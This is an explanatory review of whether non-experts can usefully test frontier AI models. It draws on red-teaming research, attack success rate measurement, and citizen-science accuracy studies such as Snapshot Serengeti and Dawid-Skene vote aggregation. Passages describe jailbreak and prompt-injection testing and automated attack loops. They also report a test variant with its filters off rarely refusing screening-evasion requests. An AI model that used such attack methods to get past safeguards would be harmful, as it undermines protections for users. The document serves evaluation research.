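# Can non-experts usefully test frontier AI? Evidence from citizen science, public red-teaming events and bug bounties

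## What people do when they test an AI system

Testing an AI system means finding out what it can do, how it behaves and how it fails. The companies that build the most advanced systems do much of this work themselves, with help from outside specialists and government institutes. Companies, nonprofits and governments have also opened some of the testing to the public, and thousands of people with no special training have tried to trick chatbots into harmful answers, rated replies or reported faults. People disagree about whether this work is worth much. Some of the longest-running evidence comes from citizen science, where researchers have spent decades measuring the accuracy of volunteers who count birds or sort photographs for them.

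A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, is one example. Unlike software built for one function, a general-purpose model can write essays, answer medical questions, fix code and operate other programs. This breadth makes frontier models hard to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers typically cannot anticipate and test all the uses of an open-ended system.

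*Evaluation* covers any structured measurement of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Much of it consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. *Red teaming* is adversarial evaluation, in which the tester tries to make the system fail or cause harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system."

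The term "red team" comes from the US military, which used it in the 1960s for the people who modeled the Soviet Union's behavior. Computer security later borrowed the idea. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on AI models along with the research literature, and found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, how to organize it or what counts as success. Red teamers have a clear advantage over a benchmark because they can adapt to the system they are testing. But a system may still have bugs even if a red team finds none. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

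### Who does the testing in late 2026

AI labs test their own models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a safety document, covers the company's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads). It also covers evaluations by two outside bodies, the research organization Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also runs large tests of its own. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its staff had three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, try to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in.

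Outside specialists often get only a short time to test a model. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. Its testers noticed that an early variant, with the separate filtering software turned off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the finding concerned one layer of protection, but it was specific enough for OpenAI to act on before release.

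The rest of the workforce is mixed. The 15 practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) were internal red teamers, outsourced red teamers, engineers and product managers with red-teaming duties, and university researchers. Members of the public take part through paid crowdwork, prize contests and open events. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue for more open events, partly because most people able to run expert tests at scale work for the laboratories, and partly because in-house teams tend to favor the developer's list of harms over the harms users would name.

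Much published red teaming no longer uses human attackers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 works on red teaming, of which 190 described automated methods and 38 described exercises with people. In a typical automated method, one language model writes an attack, a second program scores the reply, and the first model revises the attack based on the score. One such method, PAIR, stops after 20 queries. The number of publications is a poor measure of hours worked, and the best current practice still mixes automated and manual attacks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Even so, anyone who organizes a crowd of testers in late 2026 has to compare it with software as well as with experts.

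### Five jobs, and how to check the results

A participant in a test may have any of five jobs, which require different skills. Depending on the job, an organizer can tell a good result from a bad one by a known answer, an automatic check, agreement among several people, or an expert's ruling.

The simplest task is labeling an item, such as marking whether a chatbot's reply contains a phone number. The organizer can score these labels against *ground truth*, the answer the scorer treats as correct. This is usually an expert's answer, and experts make mistakes too. If the organizer knows the answers to some items in advance, they can mix these *gold questions* in with the rest to train or score participants. For the other items, the organizer asks several people and combines their answers (*aggregation*).

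Most people picture red teaming as a search for failures. For example, a participant chats with a travel assistant until it recommends a train that does not exist. Some attacks can be checked automatically. If the organizer hides a password in the system and asks participants to extract it, a program can look for the password in the output. Most harms cannot be checked this way, so a person or another model has to decide whether the attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the true criterion of success (say, an expert's reading of the company's policy) from the verdict of the judge who scores the replies. The organizer normally sees only the verdicts.

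In one example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. Yet the measured success rates are 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second. The second looks less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' replies. On the second system's replies, the judge recognizes 90 percent of successful attacks but also counts 30 percent of failed ones as successes, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60.

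Those percentages are *attack success rates*: successful attacks divided by attacks made. They can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as one attack. Suppose a forbidden request works one time in a hundred. If each try counts as an attack, the rate is 1 percent. If an attack consists of 392 tries and succeeds whenever any of them works, the chance of success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent. The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed, in which one attack method scored 89 percent with 392 replies to choose from and another scored 31 percent with a single reply per request. In their own experiment, they sent undisguised requests to Llama 2, an older open model, fifty times each, at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests.

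If an attack works once in a thousand tries, a thousand people making ten independent attempts each will almost certainly succeed at least once. A count of successes from a public event therefore reflects the number of attempts as well as the weakness of the model. The attacks also need to seek answers that the model should not give. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts on political activities in one published test set and judged that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly within the rules.

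The organizer's instructions also affect what testers find. Feffer and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real briefings for human red teamers into 45 versions and gave each to an AI attacker, which made a total of 22,500 attacks on five models. Examples of harm in the briefing were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both did better than descriptions in between. Because the attackers were programs, the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in people, but it suggests that the wording of a briefing partly determines what an exercise can discover.

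Judging the quality of an answer is more a matter of preference than of fact. For example, a participant may choose the better of two replies to a request for a condolence letter. There is no answer key, but agreement among people is a natural check because people will read the letter. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the replies concern drug doses. Ten laypeople may well agree on the more fluent reply when it is wrong, so an expert has to decide. On subjects such as stereotyping or hate speech, people disagree about what the harm is, and a split vote may be an accurate result.

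A *flaw report* is an argument, backed by documented evidence, that a model systematically departs from what its documentation says. Suppose a company describes its homework helper as reliable in arithmetic, and a parent notices that it gets fractions wrong whenever the numbers are in words. One screenshot wouldn't show that the error is systematic, but the parent could make a report from thirty conversations with the same error and the sentence of documentation they contradict. A program can rerun the conversations, but somebody competent still has to decide whether the flaw is valid and important. This step, called adjudication, takes time even when the report is worthless. Companies buy such reports through *bug bounties*, which are standing offers to pay for valid reports of faults. Several AI developers have set them up, according to Bengio and colleagues.

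In the remaining job, researchers measure how well the participants themselves perform. For example, two groups of people try to repair a dripping tap, one with a chatbot and the other with ordinary web search, and a plumber inspects the taps. The difference between the groups is the *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The check on the results comes from the study's design, which needs an outcome that someone can verify and a fair comparison group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes ordinary red teaming for not measuring uplift. Exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could have used the text or done as well with a search engine. Non-experts can be the right participants for this job, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model helps beginners has to test it with beginners.

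### Who is in the crowd

A *crowd* is a large group recruited by open call, with no test of expertise at entry, so its members vary widely in ability. Many are untrained members of the public, such as a retired teacher who signs up out of curiosity or a crowdworker who does the task for pay. Others are skilled amateurs who have no professional training but have put in long hours, such as hobbyists who trade jailbreaks online. Some are professionals, such as a security consultant who enters a prize contest at the weekend. A *non-expert*, or novice, is a person without professional training in the subject that the task requires, so the security consultant is an expert when the task is breaking into software but a novice when it involves virology.

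Organizers often mix these groups on purpose. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise from the fall of 2024 that was open to any US resident aged eighteen or older. The organizers also specifically invited AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, software engineers, lawyers and policymakers, and 457 people enrolled. If such a group does well, the result supports a claim about untrained people only if the organizers recorded who found what. Published categories don't always include every kind of participant. The review by Feffer and colleagues (2026) sorts people into the general public, crowdworkers, domain experts and expert red teamers, which leaves no place for skilled amateurs. In the exercises they reviewed, pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for experts, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Participants differ widely across both public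 AI tests and citizen science projects, so a success in one can't be assumed to apply to another without checking who took part.

Expert and crowd testers differ in access as well as skill. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues (2024) examined, crowdworkers had limited time and could use the models only through a standard interface, while experts had fewer limits on time and sometimes received versions without safety guardrails. Some crowdworkers kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder targets may have gone untested. If experts do better under these conditions, it is partly because they have more time and access.

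### When a crowd is worth the cost

A crowd is useful if it adds valid findings or measurements that experts or automated tools would miss, or would obtain only at higher cost. The cost of a crowd includes the prizes, the software, the staff who run the event, and the experts' time spent reading submissions, including those they reject. High turnout and a large number of submissions therefore do not by themselves show that a crowd was useful.

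Non-experts face a high bar when the task is searching for failures. Human experts and attack algorithms can already consistently draw harmful behavior out of frontier models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so showing once more that a model can fail adds very little. A crowd may still help, because red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and people from many countries and occupations may run into failures that a small team would not think to look for. For labels and preference judgments, the case for non-experts depends more on cost. Many ordinary people may give an answer as good as an expert's for less money, and an organizer can check whether they do by scoring both.

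Published accounts rarely include enough information for the full calculation. Feffer and colleagues (2024) found that organizers usually disclosed the cost of a crowd, including the hourly rate for crowdworkers in one case, but not the cost of teams of subject experts.

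## How accurate volunteers are: reviews of ecological monitoring

Ecologists have relied on volunteers for more than a century. The Christmas Bird Count, run by the American conservation group the National Audubon Society, began in 1900, and *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) counts more than 200 publications that used its data. Much of the volunteers' work resembles labeling in an AI test, because they name a plant or bird and a researcher can compare their answer with a professional's. Reviewers who have collected such comparisons disagree about how accurate volunteers are, largely because they measure accuracy in different ways.

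### An average over 63 studies

Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, combined results from studies that compared volunteers with professionals. They started with 16 studies from an older review and followed citations until they found nothing new, which gave them 72 papers published before 2014. They dropped nine, mostly for lacking usable numbers or a direct comparison with professionals. The remaining 63 papers contained 1,363 comparisons, because most studies tested volunteers on several tasks or species. The tasks ranged from counting animals to measuring nitrogen in water.

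The original researchers had used more than ten statistical methods, so Aceves-Bueno and colleagues sorted the results by type and set a minimum threshold for each.

| Type of result | Comparisons | Threshold | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement with professionals | 525 | At least 80 percent | 55 percent |
| Test for a difference from professionals | 528 | No significant difference | 62 percent |
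| Correlation with professionals | 81 | At least 0.5 | 51 percent |

They call these "relatively low standards for accuracy," and each of them can let poor data through. Percent agreement does not correct for chance. If a plant is missing from 90 percent of the plots in a survey, a volunteer who writes "absent" every time without looking will agree with an accurate professional 90 percent of the time. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recommend also reporting Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would give this volunteer a score of about zero. A correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a volunteer who always counts twice as many birds as there are gets a perfect score of 1.

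The 62 percent figure is the easiest to misread, because some of the comparisons without a significant difference may have had too little data to reveal one. A significance test checks whether a difference is too large to put down to chance, and in a small study even a big error may not be significant. When Aceves-Bueno and colleagues pooled the tests, they found significant differences between volunteers and professionals overall, but the pooled result doesn't show how large those differences were.

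The researchers who ran the original studies were more positive. They described the volunteers' data with words such as "accurate" or "reliable" in 73 percent of the abstracts and judged it negatively in only 13 percent. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues suggest two reasons. A study with many comparisons usually includes some with good results, which may be enough for the researchers' purpose. Researchers also have no agreed definition of "reliable," so one may accept 70 percent agreement where another would reject it.

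Agreement was higher in some kinds of project than in others. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts percent agreement from a project's features. Agreement was 22 percentage points higher when volunteers had received training. It was 45 points higher on land, and 54 points higher at sea, than in fresh water. The largest difference, 68 points, was between volunteers with an economic or health stake in the results and volunteers without one. Agreement was 13 points lower for people who took part repeatedly than for people who took part once, which surprised the reviewers. They also write in their abstract that larger groups produced better data, but in the regression the effect of group size was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

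The equation suggests which features may matter, but it is a poor way to predict a project's accuracy. It accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in agreement. For trained volunteers with a stake in a marine project, it predicts 74.9 + 54.5 + 22.1, or about 151 percent agreement, which is impossible. The projects also differed in many ways, so a feature associated with better data may not have caused the improvement.

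The sample is also limited as evidence about untrained people, because three quarters of the studies provided training. The studies tended to be short and small, and only two involved more than 1,000 people. The averages therefore describe briefly trained volunteers in small projects better than they describe large, untrained crowds.

### Professionals make mistakes too

Most of these comparisons treat the professional's answer as correct. Lewandowski and Specht (2015), in an earlier systematic review of volunteer surveys, noted that researchers usually assumed professionals collected better data. They found seven cases in which researchers had held both groups to the same standard of accuracy, and the professionals were more accurate in only four. This is a reason to question the assumption, but seven cases are too few to show how often professionals are better. Even if the seven were a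 random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent.

There is more evidence that professionals are fallible. Kosmala and colleagues collected examples from ecology:

- In aerial surveys in Alaska, single experienced observers recorded only 68 percent of the moose that researchers knew were there, even under ideal conditions.
- Professionals who estimated how much of a patch of shore each organism covered produced results that were only 77 to 87 percent similar to one another.
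- Experts who identified large African animals in photographs were right 96.6 percent of the time. Most of their errors came from fatigue and data entry.

When volunteers are scored by how often they agree with a professional, the professional's mistakes can make them look less accurate than they are. In Crall and colleagues' (2011) study of invasive plants, professionals were right 88 percent of the time. If an equally accurate volunteer judged whether a plant was present or absent, and the two made their mistakes independently, they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79 of the time. The volunteer would narrowly miss the 80 percent threshold despite being as accurate as the professional. If the two tended to make the same mistakes, they would agree more often, and the agreement would hide their shared errors. An organizer who scores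 a crowd's judgments of chatbot replies against a single expert faces the same problem. Having two experts judge some of the items independently would show how much agreement is realistic.

Kosmala and colleagues reach the more favorable conclusion that well-designed projects can produce high-quality data, which they define as data about as accurate and unbiased as professionals produce. They report that volunteers typically identify species correctly 70 to 95 percent of the time, and that projects can improve on this by testing the instructions on a few people first, training volunteers, having several people answer the same question, or sending doubtful records to experts. They add that many biases in volunteers' data, such as overlooking hard-to-find animals, also occur in professional data.

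The review by Kosmala and colleagues is consistent with the averages. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues counted how often volunteers met a threshold across all the studies they found, good and bad. Kosmala and colleagues selected methods and examples that work, which shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Two of the reviewers, Kosmala and Swanson, had also worked on the main accuracy study of Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife photo project that supplies many of their review's examples.

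Both reviews also depend on what gets published. Teams whose volunteers did badly have less reason to write about them, which would make volunteers look more accurate than they are. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues also suspect that the studies they reviewed had better data than usual because most of the researchers had set out to test data quality and so took more care over it. But the published record could also understate volunteers' accuracy, because long-running projects with many volunteers rarely appear in such studies and may well have better data. Kosmala and colleagues add that even projects with good data have trouble getting published because scientists distrust volunteers.

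Whether volunteers are accurate enough depends on the purpose, so an organizer can't judge it from an average. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recommend that researchers decide how much accuracy they need before collecting data. Rough estimates are enough to notice a catastrophic loss of mussels along a coast, but the same volunteers might be useless for detecting a small decline.

### Easy species and hard species

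Volunteers' accuracy depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. In the study by Crall and colleagues, volunteers correctly identified "easy" plant species 82 percent of the time, close to the professionals' 88 percent, and "hard" species 65 percent of the time. Difficulty can also depend on what volunteers are asked about a specimen. Kosmala and colleagues cite a study in which seventh graders correctly identified a crab's species 95 percent of the time and its sex 80 percent of the time.

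A high overall accuracy rate can also hide a large share of false reports of rare species. In a hypothetical survey of 10,000 plants, 100 belong to a rare species. Volunteers recognize 65 of the 100 and mistake 2 percent of the other 9,900 for the rare species. They are right about nearly 98 percent of the plants, but they report the rare species correctly 65 times and wrongly 198 times, so about three out of four reports of it are wrong. Similarly, even careful participants looking for a rare failure in a chatbot may report more false alarms than real cases.

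More recent work supports the contrast between easy and hard species. Mesaglio and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 experts to check plant records from three national parks in Western Australia. The records came from iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photographs of wildlife and help identify them. Of 7,000 records that already had a species name, 92 percent were correct, according to Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia*. For sundews, which are small carnivorous plants, 99 percent were correct, but in the genus *Geleznowia*, 28.9 percent of the names were wrong. Until 2020 botanists recognized only one species of *Geleznowia*, so there were no others in the genus to confuse it with, but since a revision in 2023 they have recognized seven in Western Australia.

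Of the wrong names in the sample, 83 percent belonged to the right genus. The experts also corrected some of their own earlier identifications. A beginner working alone should expect to score lower than the 92 percent, because iNaturalist users can correct one another before an expert looks.

iNaturalist ran a broader test of its own on a random sample of 10,000 observations. Accuracy was high for common plants, insects and birds in North America and Europe, which were also the groups with the most certain estimates. A random sample contains few observations of rare species, so it says least about the records that most need checking.

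### What checking costs

Ecologists call checking species names *verification*. An expert looks at the photograph or specimen if there is one. Otherwise, the expert judges whether the species is plausible for that place and date, and perhaps whether the observer is usually right. The expert then accepts the record, asks for more information or corrects the name.

Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, looked for how 259 volunteer recording schemes verified their records and found the methods of 142. Experts checked records in 118 of these schemes. In 24 schemes the participants settled identifications among themselves, and 14 used software, always together with another method. The experts often have little evidence to check, since 183 of the 259 schemes accepted sightings without a photograph, recording or specimen. Large numbers of records,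 and a shortage of experts for some regions and groups of species, can also mean that records wait a long time for a check or never get one.

Experts spend much of this effort confirming names that were already right. Baker (2024), a doctoral thesis also called *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, analyzed about 213,000 beetle and fly records from iRecord, a UK website for wildlife sightings. Experts had changed the species name in about 9,500 of them, with rates from 4.0 to 6.1 percent depending on the group. If each check took one minute, checking all the records would have taken more than 3,500 hours.

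Despite the low correction rate, a beginner might misidentify more than one beetle in twenty. Some of the people who send in records are experienced naturalists, and anyone who can't name a beetle can leave it out. Baker also included only records with evidence, such as a photograph. But the analysis left out insect families in which experts changed fewer than 3 percent of the names, so the correction rate across all beetles and flies would be even lower.

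Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what the data are for. Baker added errors to records of British butterflies and recalculated how much of each species' range lay inside protected areas. The errors had little effect on the estimate for widespread species, but for species with small ranges, false records made the range look larger than it was and distorted the estimate. Baker concludes that schemes should consider whether they need to verify every record.

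Some schemes already send experts only the doubtful records. In Project FeederWatch, volunteers count the birds at their feeders, and a filter flags unlikely species and unusually high counts. A regional expert then asks the volunteer for details or a photograph. Kosmala and colleagues report that only 1.3 percent of observations needed expert review over three years. They also cite a study of ladybugs in which having experts check volunteers' identifications was cheaper than having experts make them all. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that in large schemes, software or other volunteers handle most records and experts take the flagged ones.

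A filter of this kind depends on a record of what is normal. Bird recorders have years of data on which species turn up where and in which month, but the organizer of a public test has no such history for a newly released AI model. Filters can also reject correct sightings. Baker and colleagues warn that this may happen when a species has moved into a new area, and they recommend updating the rules as unexpected sightings accumulate. In an AI test, a filter could discard the unexpected failures that are a main reason to invite a crowd.

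## Combining many volunteers' answers: Snapshot Serengeti

An organizer without past records to build a filter from can instead show the same item to several people and see whether they agree. Snapshot Serengeti does this with photographs from Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. Volunteers identify the animals in them, and the project's researchers have compared several thousand of the volunteers' answers with those of experts.

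The photographs come from 225 camera traps, automatic cameras triggered by heat and motion. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes the first three years, from June 2010 to May 2013, when the cameras produced 1.2 million image sets, each a burst of one to three pictures. More than 28,000 registered users and about 40,000 unregistered ones gave 10.8 million answers. They found animals in about 323,000 sets. In the rest, heat or moving plants had set off the camera.

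The volunteers had no formal training and took no test. They chose from 48 options, most of them single species, and could narrow the list by features such as horn shape. They also counted the animals. The researchers left out an "I don't know" button because people had overused it in an earlier trial. Some volunteers who weren't sure clicked "nothing here" instead.

### From votes to one answer

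The website stopped showing an image set if the first five people all clicked "nothing here," if ten people in total did so, or if ten people named the same species. Otherwise the set stayed up until it had 25 answers that named a species. This rule saved effort because an empty set might need only five answers. In practice, volunteers classified images faster than the cameras produced them, so sets with animals received 11 to 57 answers.

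The researchers then applied a *plurality* rule, accepting the species with the most votes even if it had fewer than half of them. For the number of animals, they took the median answer.

Swanson and colleagues print the votes for a few pictures. In one, ten people chose spotted hyena, two chose warthog, one chose jackal and one chose wildcat. The plurality answer, spotted hyena, was right. In another, impala, Grant's gazelle and dik-dik (a very small antelope) received five votes each, and the other ten people chose something else or saw nothing. The project recorded impala, which was right, although it had no more votes than the gazelle or the dik-dik.

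The researchers measured this kind of disagreement with an index called *evenness*. If pᵢ is the share of votes for species i, and S is the number of different species that anyone named, then

evenness = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln S.

The calculation leaves out "nothing here" votes. Evenness is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are split equally among all the species named. It is about 0.65 for the hyena picture and 0.95 for the impala picture.

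### How often the vote was right

Five researchers with long experience of identifying wildlife classified 4,149 randomly chosen sets that contained animals. The volunteers' combined answer matched the experts' answer in 96.6 percent. Among the 142 sets that didn't match, the volunteers named the wrong species in 65, missed one of two species in 42, and reported an extra species in 5. The experts judged the remaining 30 impossible to identify, and these errors were unavoidable because volunteers couldn't give that answer.

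In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (2016), the same team focused on pictures with only one species. The volunteers' combined answers were right for 97.9 percent of 3,829 pictures. Individual volunteers were right about 85 percent of the time and individual experts 96.6 percent, so the combined answers were slightly more accurate than an expert working alone. The figures for the combined answers and the experts may be a little too high, however, because two of the researchers settled the cases in which an expert disagreed with the volunteers or found the picture difficult. A mistake made by both an expert and the volunteers would usually have counted as correct.

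The overall figure also depends heavily on two easy species. Wildebeest and zebras account for about 60 percent of the experts' identifications in the 2015 comparison. The volunteers got 99.4 percent of these right, and about 95 percent of everything else. They recognized giraffes in all 92 sets that had them, but Grant's gazelles in only 55 of 67. They mistook most of the other Grant's gazelles for Thomson's gazelles, which look similar.

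Volunteers were least accurate with rare species. In the 2016 analysis, accuracy was 70 percent for jackals and 50 percent for aardwolves. Collecting more votes per picture improved accuracy for these two species, up to about ten votes. It barely helped with civets, genets and striped hyenas, which volunteers often reported when the picture showed something else, and accuracy for these species was still low after 30 votes. Swanson and colleagues suggest that people have few chances to learn what a rare animal looks like and are especially eager to report one.

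Counting the animals was harder than naming the species. The combined count matched the experts' count exactly in about 76 percent of cases. It matched 97.5 percent of the time when a picture showed one animal, but only 18.5 percent of the time when it showed ten. The experts also had trouble, agreeing with one another on the count in only 74 percent of the 135 pictures that more than one of them had classified. When some animals were close and others far away, some people apparently counted only the close ones. These people were answering a different question, so the remedy is clearer instructions rather than more votes.

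Disagreement among volunteers was a good warning of error. When evenness was below 0.5, the combined answer was right 99.8 percent of the time. Above 0.5 it was right 85 percent of the time, and above 0.75 only 71 percent. An expert who reviews only the disputed pictures will mostly confirm the volunteers' answer, but has far fewer pictures to look at. Swanson and colleagues recommend that researchers studying a rare species also check disputed pictures of its lookalikes. This can catch rare animals that volunteers mistook for common ones, mistakes that a filter for unlikely reports would miss.

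Other projects cannot count on matching Snapshot Serengeti's 97.9 percent accuracy. *Camera settings and habitat type influence the accuracy of citizen science* compares the project with two other crowdsourced camera-trap projects, which reached 93.5 percent in the Amazon and 83.4 percent in Kenya. The paper recommends taking bursts of three pictures and using a short field of view, so the photographs probably account for part of the difference.

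Snapshot Safari, a network of wildlife surveys across eastern and southern Africa, now combines volunteers with machine learning (Palmer, Huebner and colleagues, 2021). The volunteers' labels from the Serengeti have become a standard benchmark for this kind of software, but models trained on them often fail elsewhere, according to *From pixels to conservation*.

### Why a vote can beat the voters

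The French mathematician Condorcet explained in 1785 why a majority can be more accurate than its members. He considered a question with two possible answers, where each voter has the same probability p of being right and makes mistakes independently of the others.

With three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the same reasoning gives

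P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick them from the group.

The table gives the results for two levels of individual accuracy. Its last column shows a group with shared errors.

| Number of voters | Each 70% accurate | Each 40% accurate | 70% accurate on average, with shared errors |
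|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 81% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 0% | close to 80% |

As a group grows, the share of its members who are right gets closer to p. The majority of a large group will therefore almost certainly be right if p is above one half and wrong if p is below it. In the second case, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

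With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more popular than each of the wrong ones. Suppose 40 percent of volunteers recognize an animal and the rest split equally among three other species. The right answer then gets 40 percent of the votes and each wrong one gets 20 percent, so a large crowd gets the animal right. If the other 60 percent all choose the same lookalike, the crowd gets it wrong. A crowd is therefore more likely to misidentify an animal with one close lookalike, such as either of the two gazelles, than one that people confuse with many others.

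### Errors that people share

Condorcet's assumption of independence rarely holds. Volunteers who never meet can still make the same mistake because they are looking at the same blurred picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) similarly notes that secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but that voters may still rely on the same misleading evidence or approach the question in the same way.

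In the last column of the table, people are right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of the items and 30 percent of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, the same as in the first column. But a very large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80 percent. Eleven voters do slightly better than thousands because a small group occasionally gets a misleading item right by luck.

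The Serengeti volunteers seem to have made some of the same mistakes. If each volunteer were right 85 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, combining five answers should give at least 97 percent accuracy, and combining ten should give more than 99 percent. When Swanson and colleagues drew random samples from the real votes, five votes gave about 90 percent accuracy, ten gave 95 percent, and twenty gave close to 98 percent, with little improvement after that.

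### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A plurality vote counts everyone equally, although some people are much better at the task than others. Kosmala and colleagues report that newcomers to Snapshot Serengeti were right 78.5 percent of the time on average, while most people who had classified hundreds of pictures were right more than 90 percent of the time. An organizer with gold questions can measure each person's accuracy directly and weight their votes by it.

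Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were working on patient records, where doctors can differ about the same patient. Their method describes each person by a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each answer the person might give for each possible true answer. It works as follows:

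1. Make a first guess at the answer to every item, for instance from the shares of the votes.
2. Treat these guesses as true. Work out how common each answer is, and fill in each person's confusion matrix by counting how often they gave each answer to each kind of item.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the answers. For each possible answer to an item, multiply how common it is by the probability that these people would have voted as they did if it were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
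4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

People who usually agree with the likely answers gain influence, which changes the likely answers on disputed items. The new answers then give better estimates of how reliable each person is.

The third step can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with three people and two categories, which could be the two gazelles. Say 20 percent of the pictures show Grant's gazelles and 80 percent show Thomson's. For one picture, the first two volunteers answer Grant's and the third answers Thomson's. Their past answers look like this:

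| Volunteer | Says Grant's when it is Grant's | Says Grant's when it is Thomson's |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% |
| Second | 65% | 30% |
| Third | 90% | 20% |

The calculation for Grant's is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For Thomson's it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of a Grant's gazelle is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent. It is this low even though two of the three volunteers chose Grant's, because Thomson's gazelles are more common and those two volunteers often mistake them for Grant's.

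The method can also use answers from people who are often wrong. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as someone who is always right. A person who answers without looking has no effect on the result.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on a language task, in which 228 crowdworkers chose the dictionary meaning that matched a word's use in a sentence. With up to 25 answers per sentence, each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for labels from trained students. The researchers found no evidence that a student's answer carried more information than a crowdworker's. However, each crowdworker had to have completed 20,000 earlier tasks with a 98 percent approval rate, so they were not a random group. The study also had no separate answer key to show which group was right when they differed.

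In *Aggregating User Input in Ecology Citizen Science Projects*, Hines, Swanson and colleagues (2015) weighted Snapshot Serengeti volunteers by their estimated accuracy. Kosmala and colleagues report that weighting helped here too, raising the accuracy of the combined answers from 96.4 to 98.6 percent.

The Dawid-Skene method fails when many people make the same mistake. It assumes that people err independently given the true answer, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. If nine out of ten volunteers call every Grant's gazelle a Thomson's, the method will label the animals Thomson's gazelles and rate the tenth volunteer, who was right, as unreliable. It also assumes that a person's error rates stay the same from one picture to the next, so it can underrate a volunteer who was given hard pictures.

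Another problem arises if most people do worse than chance. The same votes on a yes-or-no question could mean that most people are right, or that most are wrong and every answer should be reversed. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), researchers have to assume that people are better than chance, at least on average, to choose between these explanations.

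The method also needs a lot of answers from each person. With 48 options, a full confusion matrix has 48 × 47 = 2,256 separate numbers to estimate, and most volunteers never see enough pictures for that. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often fits noise when the dataset is small. It describes simpler versions, including one with a single accuracy figure per person, which is easier to estimate but can't show that someone is good at identifying zebras and bad at identifying gazelles.

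### A bias that voting left in place: Galaxy Zoo

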